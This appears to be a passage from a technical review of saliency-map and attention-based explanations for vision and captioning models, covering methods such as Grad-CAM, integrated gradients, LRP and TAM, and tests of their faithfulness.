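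In one example, the map highlighted all the kites and people the caption mentioned, although they were small. In another, it highlighted a man and a pizza but not the woman nearby, whom the caption left out.

They then compared the maps with DenseCap, a different model that proposes boxes in an image and writes a caption for each. They took DenseCap's captions for three boxes in a photograph and computed neuraltalk2's Grad-CAM map for each caption. The bright areas agreed with the boxes, even though neuraltalk2 was trained without boxes. This shows that the map changes with the text in a sensible way, which guided backpropagation (described below) largely fails to do. It is weaker evidence about what drives neuraltalk2's own captions, because neuraltalk2 did not write these captions, the boxes mark the regions that DenseCap described, and the comparison rests on examples without a score.

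Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) do report scores for a later comparison, in *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning*. They used BLIP, a captioning model whose text part uses cross-attention, in which positions in the text draw on positions in the image. They compared BLIP's raw attention weights with the product of each weight and its gradient, which they call Grad-CAM. They multiplied the two because a weight can be large while its gradient is almost zero. The product is close to the gradient-weighted attention of the previous section and, unlike the original Grad-CAM, does not average the gradients over positions. On the RefCOCO+ dataset, they measured how often each map picked out the object that people had linked to a phrase. The product from the seventh of BLIP's 12 layers did so most often, by a wide margin.

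That result measures plausibility, since the maps were compared with human annotations. BLIP has one part that writes captions and another that scores how well a caption matches an image, and the map that agreed best with the annotations came from the matching part. It explains why "fish" scored as a good match for the photograph, which may differ from why BLIP wrote "fish". Explaining why BLIP wrote the word would require the caption writer's maps, which agreed less well with the annotations.

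### From the score back to the pixels

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap on a coarse grid. Three other methods pass a score backwards through the network to individual pixels, each using its own rule.

Guided backpropagation, which Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, changes how gradients pass through ReLU steps, which most convolutional networks have after nearly every layer. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU if the unit's activation $a$ is positive, and stops otherwise. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient $g$ arriving from the layer above to be positive:

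$$g_{\text{passed}} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } a > 0 \text{ and } g > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a unit with activation 3 and gradient −2, ordinary backpropagation passes on −2 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. Discarding negative gradients at every layer produces sharp images of edges and textures, but the result is no longer the gradient of the score and barely depends on which score is chosen. Selvaraju and colleagues show almost identical images for "cat" and "dog".

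Guided Grad-CAM combines the two methods by multiplying the guided backpropagation image, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog beside it. The Grad-CAM paper interprets the stripes as features that matter for that class. However, Grad-CAM supplies only the rough location. The stripes come from guided backpropagation, which produces much the same image for every class, so they could appear even if the model had recognised the cat by its outline.

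Integrated gradients address a different weakness. Suppose the score of "frisbee" rises with the brightness $x$ of a pixel until $x = 1$ and then levels off. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so an ordinary gradient map leaves the pixel dark, although the score would fall if the pixel turned black. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017 to average the gradient along a path from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, to the actual image $x$:

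$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

$F$ is the score, and $t$ runs from the baseline to the image. If the slope in the example is 1 before the levelling off, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the pixel's value has changed by 2, so its attribution is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is how much it raised the score. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Programs approximate the integral by computing the gradient at a series of steps along the path.

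The heatmap depends on the choice of baseline. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black dog gets no attribution however much the model depends on it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output score as "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below, then among the units below those, down to the pixels. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

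$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{m} a_m w_{mj}}\, R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each unit relevance in proportion to what it contributed. Suppose a unit with relevance 4 has two inputs, one with activation 2 and weight 3, the other with activation 1 and weight −2. Their contributions are 6 and −2, which sum to 4, so the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2 and the total stays at 4. If the contributions were 6 and −5.9, the sum would be only 0.1, and the inputs would receive 240 and −236. To avoid this, practical versions add a small number to the sum before dividing by it, or treat positive and negative contributions separately. There are therefore several LRP rules, and they can give different maps. AttnLRP adds the further rules that transformers need for attention.

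Integrated gradients and LRP keep negative contributions, which Grad-CAM's ReLU sets to zero. If the two-channel example came from a network like Zhou and colleagues', the score would be 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 8 = 1. The signed map, with 2 and −1 in its top row, also adds up to 1, whereas the displayed map adds up to 2. With signs, a viewer can see that some evidence counted against the output, and an engineer can look for the region that nearly changed it. Sun and colleagues applied LRP to captioning models for reasons like these, and a later section covers their results.

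Under integrated gradients, a negative value for "frisbee" means that changing the region's pixels from the baseline to their actual values lowered the score of "frisbee". It does not mean that the region supports "ball", and another baseline could reverse the sign. A value of zero can result from positive and negative contributions that cancelled out.

### The Token Activation Map

When a vision-language model describes a picture, the heatmaps for related words tend to overlap. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the team that studied BLIP) gives the example of a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork. The ordinary activation map for "fork" also highlights the plate. The paper's method, TAM, tries to remove this overlap in three steps.

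TAM's first step adapts CAM. To choose a word, the model scores each word in its vocabulary by multiplying the vector at the current text position by that word's weight vector. TAM instead multiplies the final vector at every image position by the weight vector for "fork" and keeps the positive results. Each result is the score "fork" would get if the model had to produce a word at that spot in the picture. Li and colleagues note that Grad-CAM gives the same map here, because the gradient of such a score is the weight vector.

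The second step subtracts what the map shares with the maps of earlier words, including those in the prompt. TAM averages the earlier maps into an interference map $E$, giving more weight to words more closely related to the current one and none to earlier copies of the same word. It then scales $E$ to fit the current map $A$ as closely as possible by least squares, subtracts it and again keeps the positive part:

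$$s = \frac{\sum_i A_i E_i}{\sum_i E_i^2}, \qquad A' = \big[A - sE\big]_+$$

Suppose the picture has four cells, containing the fork, the plate, the tablecloth and the wall. If the map for "fork" is (6, 4, 1, 1) and the interference map is (1, 5, 1, 1), then $s$ = 28/28 = 1. The difference is (5, −1, 0, 0), which is positive only in the fork's cell.

The third step removes isolated bright cells. TAM moves a 3 by 3 window over the map, sorts the nine values, and replaces the centre with a weighted average in which the middle-ranked value counts most. Li and colleagues call this a rank Gaussian filter. It suits the speckled maps these models produce, but it can also remove an object that fills only one cell, since it can't distinguish the object from a speckle.

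On captions by Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, TAM's maps overlapped the named objects by 27.4 per cent, against 21.2 for CAM. They also scored 68.4, against 51.9 for CAM, on a measure that rewards blank maps for words such as "the". The filter accounts for most of the gain in overlap, and subtraction for most of the gain on the other measure. Li and colleagues say that both measures concern plausibility. They considered faithfulness tests unsuitable because changing the image also changes the text the model generates.

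TAM's maps may not show what produced the word. The entries of a CAM map add up to the score, but those of a TAM map do not, because the model computes the word from the vector at the text position. TAM uses the final vector at each image position, but other positions can draw only on the vectors from earlier layers. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a study of reasoning in vision-language models, overstates what TAM shows by describing it as the "direct contribution" of image positions to a word. TAM shows which positions hold information resembling the word, but the model may not have used that information.

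It is also unclear what counts as interference. The image normally comes before the caption, and each position draws only on earlier ones, so the caption doesn't affect the vectors at the image positions. Before subtraction, the map for "fork" would be the same if the caption had never mentioned a plate. The overlap between the two words' maps must therefore come from the image vectors and from similarities between the words' weight vectors. Some of this overlap may be real evidence, since a plate makes a fork more likely. In "a red frisbee", both "red" and "frisbee" should highlight the disc. If the interference map had exactly the same shape as the map for "frisbee", subtracting it by least squares would leave a blank map.

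Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, saw this risk and reversed the weighting, so that the earlier words least related to the current one count most in the interference map. On the same model and captions, the combined score for both measures was 31.6 with the filter but no subtraction, 39.1 with TAM's weighting, and 41.8 with the reversed weighting. Two opposite ideas of what interference is both produce neater maps, so neatness can hardly settle which idea is right.

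Liang and colleagues also tested faithfulness. To stop the text from changing, they held the caption fixed while altering the image, and measured the probability of the same word after the same preceding words. When they removed the 10 per cent of pixels that TAM ranked highest, the log probability of object words in InternVL2.5-8B fell by 1.07 on average, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 0.34. Removing the pixels that CAM ranked highest lowered it by 0.12, a factor of 0.89. On Qwen2-VL-2B the falls were similar, at 0.94 for TAM and 0.87 for CAM. TAM's maps therefore tend to mark pixels that affect the word's probability, although the comparison has no random control and the advantage over CAM depends heavily on the model.

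In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each image position adds directly to a word's score. They apply the word's weight vector to what each attention head brings from that image position to the text position, then sum over heads and layers. To save time, they leave out indirect routes, in which information from the image first passes through another position, and accept that this may make the result somewhat less faithful.

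The comparison used captions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B generated for 1,000 photographs. The table gives the caption's log probability, rescaled so that 100 is its value with the full image and 0 is its value with a blank image.

| Method | Top 15% of pixels removed (lower is better) | Only the top 15% shown (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.4 | 2.5 |
| Raw attention | 78.9 | −0.1 |
| TAM | 79.3 | 23.5 |
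| AttnLRP | 64.2 | 12.1 |
| Direct contributions (Gong and colleagues) | 59.5 | 14.4 |

The pixels TAM ranks highest do the most to restore the caption when shown alone, but removing them does no more damage than removing the pixels with the most attention. A likely reason is that the model can often predict the object from the rest of the photograph. AttnLRP and direct contributions, which both trace the model's own computation of the word, find pixels whose removal damages the caption more. Yet in Li and colleagues' tests on Qwen2-VL-2B, AttnLRP's combined plausibility score was less than half of TAM's, so anyone choosing between the two by eye would probably have picked TAM.

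## How can we test whether a heatmap is faithful?

People may favour a heatmap because it looks neater, so researchers need something other than appearance to check it against. No known correct heatmap is available for comparison. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), anyone who already knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Access to the network's weights doesn't solve the problem, because almost every pixel has some effect on the output and the weights alone don't determine which effects should count.

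Researchers instead change something, usually the image or the network, and compare the result with what a faithful map would lead them to expect.

### Occlusion and RISE

The simplest experiment is occlusion. A program covers part of the image with a plain square, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. Sliding the square across the image gives a heatmap of these falls. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-pixel square and moved it 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs for a 224-pixel image if the square stays inside the frame.

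An occlusion map is both an explanation and a test, since each value comes from an experiment that covers part of the image with a square and measures how the model's output changes. But a viewer may want to know the effect of removing a particular object, and a square may cover too much or too little to show that. A square that covers a frisbee may also cover a dog's muzzle, and a square in the middle of a bus leaves most of the bus visible.

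RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues propose, hides many places at once. It switches the cells of a 7 by 7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the pattern into a mask with soft edges, and multiplies the image by the mask. It repeats this thousands of times (4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet50). The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the model's average output over the masks that leave it visible:

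$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M$ the mask and $f$ the output. The output can be the probability of the next word after a partial caption, so RISE works on captioning models without access to their gradients or attention weights. In one classification example, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Some maps are noisy because RISE uses only a sample of the possible masks.

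### Two dogs

Suppose an image shows two dogs in a park. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 with both dogs visible, 0.88 with either one hidden and 0.10 with both hidden. If we hide one region at a time, each dog scores only 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, because either dog alone is nearly sufficient for the prediction. The occlusion map would therefore be almost dark over both dogs, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the model had relied on the park.

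RISE works better here. If the masks show or hide each dog independently half the time, the first dog's score is the average of 0.90 and 0.88, or 0.89. A patch of grass that has no effect gets the average over all four combinations, 0.69. Both dogs stand out from the grass, although the map doesn't show that removing only one of them would barely lower the model's score.

Hiding either dog alone causes a fall of 0.02, but hiding both causes a fall of 0.80, so no pair of additive scores can describe this model. Scores of 0.02 each would predict a fall of only 0.04 for hiding both, and scores of 0.40 each would predict a fall of 0.40 for hiding one. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result: additive scores cannot model some extremely simple functions, even with just one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, which here would mean giving the pair of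 dogs a single score of 0.80.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two tests that work for any heatmap. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and plots the probability of the predicted class. A good map makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under it is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. Here a good map makes the curve rise early, so a larger area is better.

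On ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. Grad-CAM had 0.123 and 0.677, and the sliding square had 0.142 and 0.662. RISE scored best on both tests, but it builds its maps from the model's responses to masked images, which is much the same thing the tests measure.

To see how the tests treat redundancy, we can divide the image of the two dogs into four equal regions, one for each dog, one for the grass and one for the sky. We assume that the grass and sky have no effect.

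| Order of regions, highest score first | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, dog, grass, sky | 0.395 | 0.795 |
| Dog, grass, sky, other dog | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Grass, sky, dog, dog | 0.795 | 0.395 |

A map that highlights only one of the two dogs does almost as well on insertion as the complete map. On deletion, it does almost as badly as a map that ranks the grass and sky above both dogs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give the one-dog map a score of 0. A random order would also average 0 in this example, so the combined score would not show that the map correctly highlights one dog.

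According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore more secondary information, while sharper maps do better on deletion. This may be why, in the paper's comparisons, RISE scores best on insertion and the paper's own method scores best on deletion. Deletion is the paper's preferred metric because its first steps stay close to the real image.

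Both tests track the probability of a single class, so they can't show whether a map highlights the regions that led the model to choose "frisbee" over "ball". If hiding a region lowers both probabilities by 0.2, the deletion curve for "frisbee" falls even though the gap between the two classes hasn't changed. Elisha and colleagues therefore measure how the gap between two classes' probabilities changes as they remove the highlighted pixels.

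### Images unlike the training data

Covering part of a photograph with a grey patch produces an image unlike anything most models saw in training. If the predicted probability then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar image. Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

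Blurring is one way to make the altered image less strange. Petsiuk and colleagues used it for insertion because an oval patch of photograph on a plain canvas might look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion they used a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Researchers can also address this problem with a random control. They remove the same number of pixels at random, and credit the heatmap only with the extra damage caused by removing the highlighted pixels instead. This works best if the random regions have the same shape as the highlighted ones, because scattered missing pixels and a solid missing block disturb a network in different ways.

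Even with a control, the choice of filling can determine the result. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared three constant fillings with attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's computation instead of filling it. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better, for a random order and the two best methods.

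| Filling | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Both methods were barely distinguishable from chance with black filling but far better than chance with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changes with the filling, but the differences between the two methods are well within the margins of error. The change in their gap to the random control is much firmer evidence that the filling affects the results. The model was also weak, with an accuracy of 57 per cent.

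Elisha and colleagues tried black, blur, noise and other fillings on photographs and report that the trends stayed the same. A difference in the images may explain part of the disagreement with the MRI study, since black is a normal colour in a photograph, but the "black" and "white" in that study lay outside the range of the scans.

The MRI study also shows that comparing Grad-CAM with attention maps can be unfair, because Grad-CAM's map is specific to one class whereas an attention map is not. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes (using absolute gradients), its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore comes from using a map specific to the output being explained.

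### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues took the objection about strange images further by making retraining part of the test. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then uses the modified images to train networks from scratch and test them. If accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, the highest-ranked pixels were more informative than randomly chosen ones. They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets, removing between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and training five networks each time.

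Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both make many noisy copies of the image and compute a map for each. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

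Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with those four features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until the 12 useless features were gone.

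ROAR's drawback is that it evaluates new networks, while the heatmaps were meant to explain the old one. If every training photograph contained two dogs and the heatmaps marked only one, the new networks could learn from the other dog and lose no accuracy, even if the old network had used only the dog that was removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, so they test several removal levels. The shape of the removed area could also reveal the label, since a bird-shaped grey patch is a good clue to "bird". *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another bias, related to how blurry the heatmaps are, in ROAR and its later variant ROAD.

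### Comparison with annotated objects

Another kind of test compares the heatmap with boxes or outlines people have drawn around objects. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box for the named object. With VGG-16 on the PASCAL VOC dataset, RISE scored a hit 87 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the best competing method. Other tests, such as those used to evaluate TAM and WISH, measure how much of the highlighted area overlaps with the object.

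These tests take little work once the annotations exist, but they penalise the map for the model's mistakes. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road under it. A faithful map would highlight the road and score a miss, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the car would score a hit. A faithful map can score poorly even when the model makes no mistake. If the model recognises dogs by their heads, and the head fills a fifth of the dog's outline, a perfectly faithful map can't overlap with the outline by more than 20 per cent.

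A high score is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if there is separate evidence that the model relies on the whole object.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps for the same image before and after. A heatmap that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned. They also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

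| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Looks similar, but positive and negative values no longer match | Mixed |

The verdicts depend partly on the measure of similarity. For integrated gradients, the ranking of pixels stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but when they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Grad-CAM passed overall, but its maps stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed when compared using SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look.

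*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also tested networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of task could explain such failures. If the digit is the only thing in the picture, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and the two maps will be alike even if the method works. They built tasks where they knew which part of the image mattered. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. The evidence consists of example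 maps, but such tasks come close to providing a known correct answer. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but they doubt that the check can separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried passed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation check but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on an occlusion test. They offer two reasons. One is that the check rewards noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

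$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are random speckle, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. Speckle that explains nothing therefore gets the best possible score, and gradient maps, which are often speckled, benefit.

The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no network built on top of them can use it, so a faithful map must stay dark there both before and after randomisation. The check can expose a method whose maps don't depend on the model, but the amount of change is a poor basis for ranking the other methods.

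Applied researchers have begun to run several of these tests together. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) combines Grad-CAM with deletion, insertion and weight randomisation to check whether a classifier used the signer's hand or the background. It uses all three because each test addresses a different way a map can mislead.

### An impossibility theorem

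All these tests evaluate heatmaps after the fact. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what anyone could infer from the scores in the first place. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) concerns methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all orders in which one could add the features. (For the two dogs, adding a dog raises the probability by 0.78 if it comes first and by 0.02 if it comes second, so SHAP gives each 0.40.)

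The theorem also assumes that the model could be any function from a rich class that includes all piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The user sees only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near this input, such as whether slightly changing a feature would change the output.

Two single-pixel models show the difficulty, because the pixel with the higher attribution is the one where small changes don't affect the score. In the earlier example, the score rose with brightness up to 1 and then levelled off, so a pixel with brightness 2 had an attribution of 1 even though small changes to it did nothing. In a second model, the score falls from 0 to −1 as brightness goes from 0 to 1, then climbs back to 0 at brightness 2 and keeps rising. The outputs at 0 and 2 are equal so, by completeness, the attribution must be 0, although the score is changing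 steeply at 2.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Let sensitivity be the probability that a user's rule detects a feature that matters, and specificity the probability that it clears one that doesn't. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "it matters" 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem states that no rule based only on complete and linear scores can guarantee better than this kind of guessing:

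$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

This is a worst-case result, so a method could still work well on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on networks trained on real data, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Rules based on SHAP and integrated gradients also performed close to random guessing on these networks.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack either property, such as the plain gradient, which is not complete. It allows for better results if the user knows more about the model, and it doesn't concern questions about replacing a feature with its baseline value. It also leaves the user free to run the model again. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and the user tries $n$ values within a distance $\delta$ of the current one. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a simple test then raises no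 false alarms and detects a variation of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = \delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten runs give a probability of 0.89 and twenty give 0.99. This approach is similar to occlusion and has the same weakness. If we varied one dog at a time, it would still seem that neither matters much.

### Why the tests disagree

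*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that rankings by ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion do not usually agree. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outperformed leading methods on existing measures. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) confirms that someone can alter a heatmap while the prediction stays the same, so a good result on ordinary images does not guarantee much about tampered ones.

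Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness measures test different claims, so it is a mistake to look for the most accurate one. They prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The first measures what happens to the output when the highlighted features are removed, the second what happens when only those features remain, and the third, called infidelity, how well the explanation's scores predict changes in the output.

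Even infidelity on its own can reverse its ranking when the alterations change. It is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual change, averaged over a chosen set of alterations. In the dog example, occlusion scores each dog 0.02 and SHAP scores each 0.40. If the alterations hide one dog at a time, the occlusion scores have an error of 0 and the SHAP scores an error of 0.14. If hiding both dogs is an equally likely third alteration, the errors become 0.19 for occlusion and 0.10 for SHAP, so SHAP ranks higher.

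Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test should be justified by how the explanation will be used. Someone who wants to know whether cropping out one dog would change the label should test single removals, but someone who suspects that the model is recognising the park has to hide both dogs.

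## Do attention weights show what drove the output?

An attention map shows numbers that the model used in its computation, but it still needs checking, as other heatmaps do. The weights are only one of the things that determine what an attention layer passes on, and different weights can lead to the same output.

### What the weights leave out

An attention layer gives the rest of the network only $z$, the weighted average of the value vectors, not the weights themselves. Suppose three positions have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give $z$ = (0.5, 0.5), so the model would produce the same word with either set, even though one map would highlight the first two positions and the other only the third.

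Such alternatives must exist whenever there are many more positions than numbers in each vector. Keeping $z$ unchanged imposes one condition per number, and keeping the total weight at 1 imposes one more. A head that averages 196 vectors of 64 numbers, a common size in image transformers, has 196 weights and 65 conditions, which leaves at least 131 independent ways to shift the weights without affecting $z$. In Xu and colleagues' captioner, the 196 vectors have 512 numbers each, so an exact alternative may not exist. Close alternatives are still likely, because neighbouring cells cover overlapping patches and tend to have similar vectors.

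However, the two maps in the small example reflect different computations. Changing only the third vector would leave $z$ unchanged if the model used (0.5, 0.5, 0), but would carry over to $z$ in full if it used (0, 0, 1). Each map can be accurate for the computation it came from, so a map is not false just because other weights would give the same output.

An attention weight also doesn't reflect the length of the value vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these contributions in the language model BERT. Earlier researchers had noticed that the separator marker after each passage in BERT's input attracts very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that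 the marker's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributes little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Raw weights are therefore most misleading for markers and punctuation, which resemble the attention sinks of vision-language models.

Accounting for vector length only partly solves the problem, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and a long vector may not affect the word the model outputs.

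### The dispute over text models

In 2019, researchers began to argue over whether attention weights in text models explain predictions at all. For *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models on tasks that included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. Most of the models had a recurrent encoder that processed the text in both directions, so the vector at one word could carry information from all the others. An attention layer averaged these vectors and a final layer made the prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the output.

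Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, so the two rankings put just under 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order (chance would give 50). When the task was to distinguish posts about hockey from posts about baseball, τ was only about 0.1. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weaker agreement. The map places a vector's weight over one word, although the information in the vector may come from elsewhere in the text.

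Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth for what drove a model's output. Many irrelevant words could also add noise to τ, but noise alone would not easily explain why gradients matched the effect of deleting single words considerably better than attention weights did.

To test the other expectation, they changed only the weights and kept the encoder's vectors fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the output was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means positive. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by 0.006. A computer search also found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the output at 0.01. For many other texts, the search found weights almost as different from the originals as the distance measure allowed. The main exception was the notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate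 the diagnosis and different weights did change the prediction.

Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They ignored the encoder and asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In models that average over sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged for 86 to 91 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence changed it even less often, so the weights carry some information. Redundancy explains part of the result, as in the example of the two dogs, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

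They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight often beat a random order. In every model with an encoder, however, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight needed fewer removals than ranking by attention weight at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better. The test somewhat favours gradients, because they estimate the effect of changing a weight, which is what the test does. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further, which supports using gradient-weighted attention maps over raw ones.

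### What would be a fair test?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that a model cannot assign weights freely, because its trained layers compute them by the same rule for every text. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text separately, without showing that any model would produce them. Because a film review has 179 tokens on average and the output is a single number, many combinations of weights will inevitably produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and that finding a second explanation does not refute the first.

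They proposed that researchers first check whether a task needs attention. When they fixed all weights at the same value, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. The task using those posts had the weakest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study, and it now looks like a poor test of attention because the model barely needs it.

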